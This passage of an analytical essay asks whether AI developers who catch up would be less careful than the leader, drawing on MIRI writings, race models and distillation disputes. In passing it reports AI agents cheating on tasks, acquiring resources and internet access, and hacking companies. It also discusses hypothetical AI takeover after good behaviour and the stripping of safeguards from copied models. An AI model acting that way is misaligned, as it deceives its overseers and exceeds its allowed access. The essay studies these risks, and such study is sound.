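# Would AI developers who catch up be less careful than the leader?

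## The urgency argument and the premise it rests on

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Many researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon after. Some of them believe a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

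According to the urgency argument, the first developer able to build very powerful AI should act quickly with it, because those who catch up will handle the same technology more recklessly. The argument's central premise, that later developers will be less careful, owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

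### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. One developer becomes the first able to build AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe.
2. Other developers gain the same ability within months or a few years.
3. Some of these later developers take less care than the first, and at least one of them would cause the catastrophe.
4. So the first developer should use its head start to prevent that, even if this means relying on a system it has not fully verified.

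The urgency argument rests on step 3, especially its first half, which compares how careful the developers would be. Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts about technology, and someone could accept both and still see little reason to prefer the first developer's gamble to anyone else's. They would have some reason, because five later developers, each as careful as the first, would still add five more chances of disaster. But the case for haste would then depend on the number of attempts, and the first developer could no longer justify its hurry by pointing to the recklessness of others.

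Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. The first developer's system must also be able to stop the others, and its own chance of causing the disaster must be smaller than the chance it removes by stopping them. The argument therefore depends on how much more careful the first developer is, as well as on whether it is more careful at all.

### What the terms mean

The leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time. OpenAI was the leader when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic was the leader by March 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. A follower is any developer, including a state, that reaches a capability after the leader, such as a rival company that matches Mythos at hacking some months later. The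 lead is the gap between the leader and the nearest follower, in time or in capability. If the leader can automate some kind of research in January and the next developer can do it in October, the lead is nine months.

Some followers publish open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. A person who downloads such a model can retrain it to answer requests that its maker trained it to refuse, so the maker's care matters much less once the files are public.

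Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misuse is different, because there an obedient system does what a malicious person wants. A follower could cause a catastrophe either way, but the MIRI writings are mostly about misalignment. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one would be lethally dangerous. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a small-scale case of misalignment from the summer of 2026, when groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

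Step 4 calls for a pivotal act, which is a single action with powerful AI that is large enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is having an AI destroy every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run large models. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term more broadly, as an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck until an ace turns up, where a black ace is a fatal superintelligence and a red ace is a good outcome. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be, though it would be highly desirable. The broader definition also includes copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed. This would not stop any other developer,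 but it counts because the researchers could work on alignment without hurry.

### Why care is not the same as risk

Care is the effort and delay a developer accepts to lower the chance of disaster. A company that spends three months testing a finished model before releasing it takes more care than one that releases it immediately. The remaining risk also depends on how dangerous the system is and how well anyone understands it.

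Suppose, for illustration, that an untried kind of system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if its developer takes no precautions, and that the leader's precautions halve this to 10%. Two years later, people know what can go wrong and everyone's tools include a standard remedy. A careless follower who does nothing further then runs a 4% risk, less than half of what the careful leader ran. But if the leader keeps its remedy secret, or avoided disaster by luck and learned nothing, the careless follower faces the full 20%.

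The same distinction appears in a comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares make on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in an entry headed "Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?" The operators at Chernobyl, they write, lacked care because they neglected the safety manuals for a reactor that scientists understood well. AI developers have no such manual, because nobody understands the inside of their systems well enough to write one, and no amount of care makes up for that.

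This matters for step 3 because a leader is by definition the first to reach each new level of capability. In Yudkowsky and colleagues' account of 2026, Anthropic "stumbled upon" Mythos's hacking ability, and OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. A leader can meet surprises like these before anyone has a remedy, whatever its attitude to safety. Showing that followers are less conscientious is therefore not enough to show that they are more dangerous.

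### Where the premise comes from

The best-known early statement is in Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI staff published years later. When an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like, he listed trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, strong security against theft, commitment to the common good, a deep grasp of the alignment problem, and enough resources to produce "a 1+ year lead over less cautious competing projects".

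He did not argue there that competitors would be less cautious. The phrase can mean that competitors in general are less cautious, or it can refer only to those that are. He expected a period of at least a year in which a project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely use for even a minimal pivotal act, but anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. The project needed its lead to cover that period so that it could finish its safety work. MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which a MIRI staff member quotes in the comments, likewise calls for a lead large enough to allow substantial time for safety. The premise was originally a reason to get ahead in order to be able to go slowly, whereas the urgency argument uses the same deadline as a reason to act before it expires.

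Yudkowsky was also comparing real competitors with a hypothetical careful project, not with the actual leader. He complained that there was "no good guy group in AGI", and he judged that DeepMind, then the best resourced, and OpenAI were both still at the bottom of the scale on understanding alignment. Anyone who applies his premise to today's leader has to show that this leader resembles the hypothetical project more than its rivals do.

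Yudkowsky does argue in the document that if the code leaked to several state agencies or groups of commercial spies, the world would very probably end, because at least one state's leadership would fail to work through the alignment problem correctly and "each of them will fear the others". He also expected knowledge to spread unevenly; others could use leaked ideas to build an AGI that nobody can align, sooner and with a tenth of the labour. This matters to the difference between care and risk, since the worked example above favoured the follower only because the remedy spread along with the capability.

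Yudkowsky made the deadline specific in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by ever weaker actors with ever less computing power. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. A leader could not escape it by building something weak and safe, because Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, could still destroy the world six months later. He chose that laboratory because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He imagined "some eager open-source collaborative" following a year later. He inferred that whoever had AGI first would have to use it to perform a pivotal act, and that any act weak enough to be safe would be too weak to work.

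*AGI Ruin* also expresses a willingness to act on an unverified system. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI able to carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death caused by someone else. But he did not think developers were on course to meet even that standard, which is where his position differs from the urgency argument. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes both points, arguing that everyone dies if the technology spreads widely, so the obvious use for one's own AGI is a pivotal act, but that doing this safely looks very difficult.

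### MIRI's later change of strategy

MIRI has since given up on that route. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that in 2023 it had made policy its priority, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Later that year, MIRI stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every path it considered except one where governments build the means to stop AI development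 and then use them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and MIRI (2026) was still arguing for a prohibition in May.

Yudkowsky and Soares now answer with a flat "No" when asked whether it is smarter to rush ahead so that the good guys have the lead. They think nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, so it makes no difference who builds one or how careful the builders say they are. They reject the idea that the leader's care would be enough, but they have not concluded that followers would be careful. The 2024 update still calls for the halt to last until "malicious or incautious actors" cannot get hold of such systems. Anyone less pessimistic about alignment can therefore still rely on the premise that followers would be less careful. Some developers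 are less pessimistic, and Anthropic's 2026 safety policy draws on a version of that premise.

### Three claims under one premise

People who say that followers will be less careful can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning can be useless for another.

They may mean that followers are, on average, less careful than the leader. If so, even a single follower is a worry, and comparing the leader's safety practices with its followers' should reveal the difference.

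Or they may mean only that the least careful of many followers is less careful than the leader, which is much easier to establish. If care has nothing to do with who is ahead, the leader is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of developers by care. With five followers, as in *AGI Ruin*, the chance that at least one is less careful than the leader is then five in six, and it rises with each new developer. The worry comes from the number of developers and how much they differ in care, not from their being behind, and it would be just as great if the leader and one of its rivals swapped places.

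A third possibility, suggested by Yudkowsky's remark about states that fear one another, is that all developers become less careful as the gap closes. The danger can then grow even as the difference in care between the leader and its pursuers disappears. This fits poorly with the urgency argument, since a leader that acts on an unverified system because rivals are near is also being less careful. It better supports measures that relieve the pressure on all developers.

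### The points in dispute

People who accept that powerful AI is dangerous and that others will follow the leader still disagree on these questions:

- Whether trailing makes a competitor take more risk, or whether the willingness to take risks is what puts a developer in front. Yudkowsky and Soares, in an entry on their book's website about reckless companies, observe that corner-cutting is often competitive: Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and Boeing played down flaws in the 737 MAX while both were giants of their industries.
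- Whether the AI companies that are behind in capability are also behind in safety practice.
- What followers do when they come close to an ability that the leader has judged too dangerous to release, and whether the leader's warnings and remedies reach them along with the ability.
- Whether foreign governments would be more reckless with such systems than the companies now in front, or more anxious to keep control of them.
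- How careful the leader itself is, especially when a rival is close.
- How large the difference in care would have to be before acting early with an unverified system became the safer choice.

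## The case that followers will be less careful

People who expect followers to be less careful than the leader usually have more than one reason. Those reasons lead to different predictions, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

### With many developers, the least careful one decides

When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and introduces it with the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but the twentieth makes a more favourable estimate and goes ahead, and all twenty are affected.

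In their model, a step has a true value, negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates that value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each actor has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be positive, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

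In the model, no actor is selfish, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The mechanism therefore requires only that there are many followers, not that they have worse motives. It also applies to agreements. A treaty that every party must ratify fails if one party thinks it is a mistake, and a voluntary pause in AI development would fail if one capable developer kept building.

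The formula assumes that the actors judge independently. AI developers hire from the same pool, read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they will make some of the same errors, and each extra developer then adds less danger than the formula implies. Rational actors can also correct for the curse by asking, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, what the step is worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. In one version of their model, two actors should each wait until they estimate the step's value at above 0.54 before acting, and four should wait for an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise treats the curse as a result of how people reason, not as a flaw in every group. Bostrom and colleagues also concede, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises, that history does not clearly support their remedy of greater reluctance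 to act alone.

The curse applies to leaders as well. If several developers could attempt a pivotal act, the first to try is likely to be the one that most overestimates the safety of its system. Anyone who distrusts followers because of the curse has the same reason to distrust a leader that feels ready to act.

### A follower has no lead to spend

Safety work takes time, and it can mean building a weaker system that people can inspect more easily. In his 2017 document, Yudkowsky thought these trade-offs made the problem unwinnable unless some project had a reasonable lead. On his scale for grading projects, being able to finish a year ahead of the field was better than the lowest grade, and a two-year lead was adequate. The scale also included a case he called unrealistic, a single worldwide project that could take ten extra years because it had no competitors.

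A leader that is nine months ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish three months ahead. If the follower stops for six months of testing and the leader does not, the follower goes from nine months behind to fifteen. The same delay leaves the leader in first place but probably ends the follower's chance of overtaking it. If being first is worth a great deal, the follower will be tempted to skip the tests.

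The temptation to skip testing is greatest for a follower close behind. A follower three years behind can't catch up by skipping six months of testing, so it has little reason to skip it. A leader whose rival is a few weeks behind also has little time for testing. The argument therefore predicts that care depends on the size of the gap, and researchers have used formal models of races to study how. If a follower that had nearly caught up still tested its models for as long as the leader did, that would be evidence against the argument.

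Current leads are shorter than the year Yudkowsky asked for. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, while Newsday cites a 2026 Stanford report that found the performance gap "effectively closed". The seven-month figure measures the lead over China, not over the nearest American rival.

### Capability is easier to copy than safety

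Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an ordinary technique, which Google uses to make small, cheap versions of its own Gemini models. A follower can also distil a competitor's model by opening accounts, sending many questions and training its own model on the useful answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

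A follower that trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model can leave out the leader's safeguards, because it chooses what to copy. If it asks only for solutions to programming problems, its training data will contain no refusals to help with a bioweapon. The leader's filters and its monitoring of suspicious accounts run on the leader's own systems, so they never enter the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. DeepSeek apparently wanted restrictions on its models, but different ones from Anthropic's.

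Anthropic made that accusation in February 2026, reporting that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

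Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, and that releasing them as open-weight models would multiply the risk. OpenAI similarly told Congress in February that safeguards are often lost when someone copies a model's capabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, described an operation that had tried since July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a stronger claim, writing that distillation allows foreign developers to "deliberately strip security protocols", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale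 espionage to steal US AI technology*.

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". AsiaOne reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm promises. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build its Kimi K3 model, independent researchers said there was no evidence for it.

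How much followers depend on copying matters more for the question of care than whether the copying happened or was wrong, which is what most of this argument is about. A developer that reached a capability through its own research may understand the dangers better than one that copied the answers. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe the dependence as heavy, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. However, some of their details do not fit together. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025.

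Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre on technology and security, is more cautious. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she sees strong evidence of distillation but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Her reading seems better, because counts of exchanges show that followers copied on a large scale but not how much copying helped them. The companies doing the counting are also losing customers to cheaper Chinese models.

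Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give a follower much more. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which is awkward to smuggle out but possible. The thief would get the model's full capability without needing the researchers, doing the months of work or spending the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The stolen model would keep some safeguards, because the leader trains refusals into the weights, but the thief could train them out.

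None of the thefts that Toner describes involved model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. But no company can yet be sure of stopping a determined state from stealing its weights. In explaining a revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a judgement by the research institute RAND that the highest level of protection for weights is "currently not possible". A reckless follower could therefore get its model by stealing it from a leader with poor security.

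If capability is easier to copy than safety, a follower's model should match the leader's at programming well before it does at refusing dangerous requests. Evaluators can check this by giving both models the same requests, as some have done with Chinese models. Equal results would be evidence against the claim that safety is harder to copy.

The leader can also change the outcome by making its models harder to copy. EconoTimes reports that, by Anthropic's own early estimate, new defences cut the data distillers could harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%. The leader can share its safety knowledge too. Toner argues that publishing test results and risk analyses would do little to help rivals catch up, because they overlap little with trade secrets.

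### Followers have less to lose

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A company worth $200 billion would have to pay in full, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. A start-up worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. Economists call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. A famous company also has customers and a reputation to protect, while volunteers who release a modified open-weight model may have neither and may not use their real names.

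The mechanism predicts that care rises with a developer's wealth and prominence, but a developer that is behind can still be large. Alibaba and Xiaomi, two of China's largest companies, are both on Anthropic's list of distillers. A rich company may also be better able to survive a scandal than a start-up whose few customers would all leave. And the arithmetic works only for damage that somebody survives to pay for. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, the owners of the rich company and the start-up would both die, and what their companies were worth would hardly matter.

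Scarce expertise is a better reason to worry about new developers. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that a new project will by default lack people who understand alignment deeply. Managers without that understanding cannot recognise it in others, so they cannot reliably hire for it, and they tend not to realise what they are missing. He thought almost nobody had it, and listed himself, his colleague Nate Soares and, with reservations, the researcher Paul Christiano as people who did. If a follower hired experienced safety staff from the leader, that would be some evidence against his argument. But by his own account the established developers lacked the understanding too, so his argument shows that newcomers will be bad at alignment, but not that they will be worse than the leader.

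### Some developers reject the danger

A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to take precautions, however much time and money it has. The usual example is Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook AI Research, the laboratory that Yudkowsky singled out in *AGI Ruin*. LeCun has for years dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and Meta became the best-known American publisher of open-weight models while he was its chief AI scientist.

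Yudkowsky gave two other examples in 2017. By his account, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was likely to see attempts to align it as attempts to keep it in chains. Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI, but in December 2015 he appeared to want to publish the code of superhuman AI for anyone to use.

These examples show that powerful people in the industry have held such views, but not that followers hold them more often. Page then ran Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, the developer Yudkowsky considered the best-resourced in the field. Musk was co-founding OpenAI, a follower at the time, but he accepted that AI was dangerous and drew a different conclusion about what to do.

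If a developer does reject the danger, neither more time nor a warning from the leader will make it more careful, but a visible accident or the law might. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These laws also bind developers who think the exercise is pointless. If sceptical developers took the same precautions as worried ones under such laws, their beliefs would be a much weaker reason to expect them to be less careful.

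### Who holds the view, and what they conclude

Yudkowsky's version covers every developer, including those in front. Other people apply the premise mainly to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay well ahead, partly because a large lead would let it slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage and a close race would not. He also urged American companies to secure their model weights and research secrets, which he thought they were in effect handing to China.

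Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He proposed denying China advanced chips so that democracies would have a few spare years to build powerful AI more carefully. He thought laws and industry standards could restrain competition among companies within democracies. Anthropic presents its defences against distillation as part of the same policy, because copying would otherwise undo the effect of the chip controls.

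Companies also use the premise that others would be less careful to justify being at the frontier at all. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. OpenAI's argument is more about who holds power. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI wanted American AI built on "democratic principles" to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from China. That is a different reason to fear Chinese success, because an authoritarian government could test its systems carefully and still use them to oppress people.

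People have acted on mistaken expectations about a rival before. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

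People who agree that followers will be less careful disagree about how the leader should use its lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want it to use some of the lead for caution. Under the urgency argument, the leader should use it to act before its system has passed every test. A company that justifies its work by the need to stay in front has a reason to do neither, because six months of extra testing would use up most of a seven-month lead.

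Chip controls, better security and defences against distillation lengthen the lead without requiring anyone to trust an unverified system. The better they work, the weaker the case for a pivotal act, even if every follower is as reckless as its critics expect.

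## The case that the leader is no more careful than its followers

People doubt that followers would be less careful than the leader for different reasons. Some think a race puts hasty developers in front. Some think later developers run less risk because they learn from earlier ones. Others think no developer is careful enough for the comparison to matter. These views are hard to combine. For example, followers can learn from a leader's disaster only if people survive it.

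### Haste may be what puts a developer in front

Suppose six developers have equal money and talent, and each divides its effort between safety and capability. The one that puts the least effort into safety advances capability fastest, so the leader is less careful than any of its followers.

Real developers also differ in money, talent and luck, which weakens the effect. Suppose haste and speed of progress both follow a bell curve, and haste explains half the variation in speed. The fastest of six developers will then be, on average, 0.9 standard deviations hastier than a typical developer. If haste explains only a tenth of the variation, the fastest will be 0.4 standard deviations hastier on average, and there is still roughly a 70% chance that at least one of the five followers is less careful than the leader, compared with 83% if haste made no difference. Even weak selection counts against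 the claim that followers are less careful on average, but it does little to rule out that the most reckless follower is less careful than the leader.

Selection also favours less careful developers only where care slows them down, and some safety work has helped developers build products. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The company later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

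The industry's record is mixed on whether haste puts a developer ahead. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but did not release it to the public. Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and overtook both in the market, as we would expect if competition favored haste. But Anthropic was in front by March 2026, even though it had waited.

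Anthropic may have become less careful as it advanced. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a company that at first doubted whether it should work on capabilities, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally thought it desirable to push towards self-improving AI. Zarkesh, who worked there for almost two years, was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might put Anthropic behind. On this account, Anthropic became hastier because it wanted to stay in front, rather than getting there through haste.

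Competition can also make developers similar in how careful they are. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at a 2026 summit in Copenhagen that even companies led by well-meaning people will disappear if they don't do what their rivals do, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) similarly says that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If they are right, the surviving companies will be about equally careful, whether they are ahead or behind.

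### What a follower inherits

A follower can start from the leader's published safety methods and test for failures that the leader has already had. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the incident. Anyone building similar agents in 2027 can read what went wrong, whereas OpenAI had no such report to learn from. Benton thinks Anthropic escaped an incident that severe partly by luck, so the lesson is useful even to a developer that was as advanced as OpenAI at the time.

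Later developers also benefit from the time others have had to look for problems. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that even if alignment were easy, a small team working alone could not be confident it had found every hidden problem. A follower can draw on years of outside research into systems like its own. It will also face any laws that legislators pass after the leader's mistakes, although those laws may not reach an anonymous group or a foreign army.

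These advantages help only with dangers that people can detect and survive, such as a model that writes faulty code or breaks into a company. If a misaligned AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, there would be no evidence of the danger until it was too late, and the second developer to build one would know no more than the first. The follower's advantages are therefore greatest for misuse and ordinary accidents, and smallest for an AI takeover, the catastrophe that worries Yudkowsky most.

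### If nobody is careful enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses the goals the system ends up with. Developers can correct a weak system when it misbehaves. But the first superintelligence will have options it did not have in any earlier test, and if it fails then, nobody will be left to correct it. The book compares the field to alchemy, where being careful brings nobody closer to making gold.

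Others who are less certain of doom share this conclusion. Bengio says in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks the technology has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future. He adds in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem.

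This does not defeat the urgency argument on its own. Suppose a careful leader would kill everyone with probability 97% and a careless follower with probability 99%. The leader is still three times as likely to avoid this, so anyone sure that one of them will go ahead should prefer the leader. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes this reply to Dai. He recalls that supporters of MIRI's old plan to build a safe superintelligence already thought the plan was very bad but that every alternative was worse, so listing its faults does not refute it. The dispute is then about whether governments could stop everyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could and must, while Byrnes thinks people can at most delay it and someone will eventually build it.

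Dai's further objection applies even if nobody can be stopped. A team cautious enough to deserve trust would never feel sure enough of its system to switch it on, so its plan would fail. A team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. If that is right, the urgency argument needs a leader that is careful in everything except the decision to act, and it is hard to see why we should expect one.

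### Companies founded to do better than the leader

Several of today's developers began as followers that distrusted whoever was ahead. OpenAI's case is the best documented because a lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made their early emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". By November he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

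Musk was more worried about power than about carelessness. In February 2016 he wrote that it would be really bad news if Google's DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI's remedy was to spread the technology widely. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that this openness "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer. He proposed sharing less as AI came closer, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

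The founders soon distrusted one another too. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make Musk himself a dictator.

The next company was Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 it described itself as "an AI safety and research company". Zarkesh writes that it was founded on the belief that AGI's developers should understand the risks and be "willing to take costly action" to avoid them.

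Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In February 2023, Altman told him by text message that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for that but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). The next month, he founded xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would be safe, because it would find humanity interesting. OpenAI's lawyers, however, described his lawsuit as a way for xAI to catch up, Fortune (2024) reports.

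Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman as chief executive, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. At launch, the company promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure and to keep safety ahead of capability, but also to advance capability "as fast as possible". Sutskever did not publicly accuse OpenAI of carelessness, and he wrote on leaving that he was confident it would build safe AGI, so his distrust can only be inferred from his actions.

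### What the founders' beliefs are worth

These beliefs could all be true at once. OpenAI might have been more careful than Google, and the three later companies more careful than OpenAI. In that case, the premise that followers are less careful than the leader has been wrong every time somebody acted on distrust of the leader. If OpenAI had carried out a pivotal act in 2021 to stop less careful developers from catching up, it would have stopped Anthropic.

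But the leaders do not agree that their followers are more careful. When two developers each think they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong, so in such disputes the belief cannot be right more than half the time. The belief is not evidence at all if a developer would hold it whether or not it was true. Zarkesh gives a reason to think this happens. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by its distrust of the alternatives, so a kinder view of its competitors would make its own work harder to defend. Zarkesh noticed this bias only after leaving and talking to people at other companies. The belief may still be true, but today's leader needs better evidence than its own conviction that its followers are reckless.

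Probably only some of the founders were right. Anthropic's claim has held up better than that of xAI, which outside graders placed well below OpenAI on safety in 2025. Founders can also be right at first and wrong later, as OpenAI's seem to have been if the people who left to start Anthropic judged it correctly. A leader's reputation for care therefore has to be checked against the most recent evidence.

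Each new company added another developer to the race, even if its founders were right about their rivals. Dai thinks MIRI's plan to build a safe superintelligence helped start the race by inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes doubts that the plan mattered, because DeepMind's founders probably never expected MIRI to build anything powerful and so had no reason to race against it. He thinks Yudkowsky's efforts to draw attention to superintelligence are a likelier cause. Byrnes's account fits the events better, but in both accounts people who feared AI helped create the companies that develop it.

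### Why a reckless rival may be no reason to race

Developers may not be in an arms race at all, as Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues with three simple games. In an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons at a cost of one unit, and a player that builds alone takes the other's ten units. Building is always the better choice. Grace then replaces the weapons with an AI that is certain to destroy everything both players own, and finally with one that has a 50% chance of doing so. The payoffs to one player are:

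| | Ordinary arms race | 50% chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

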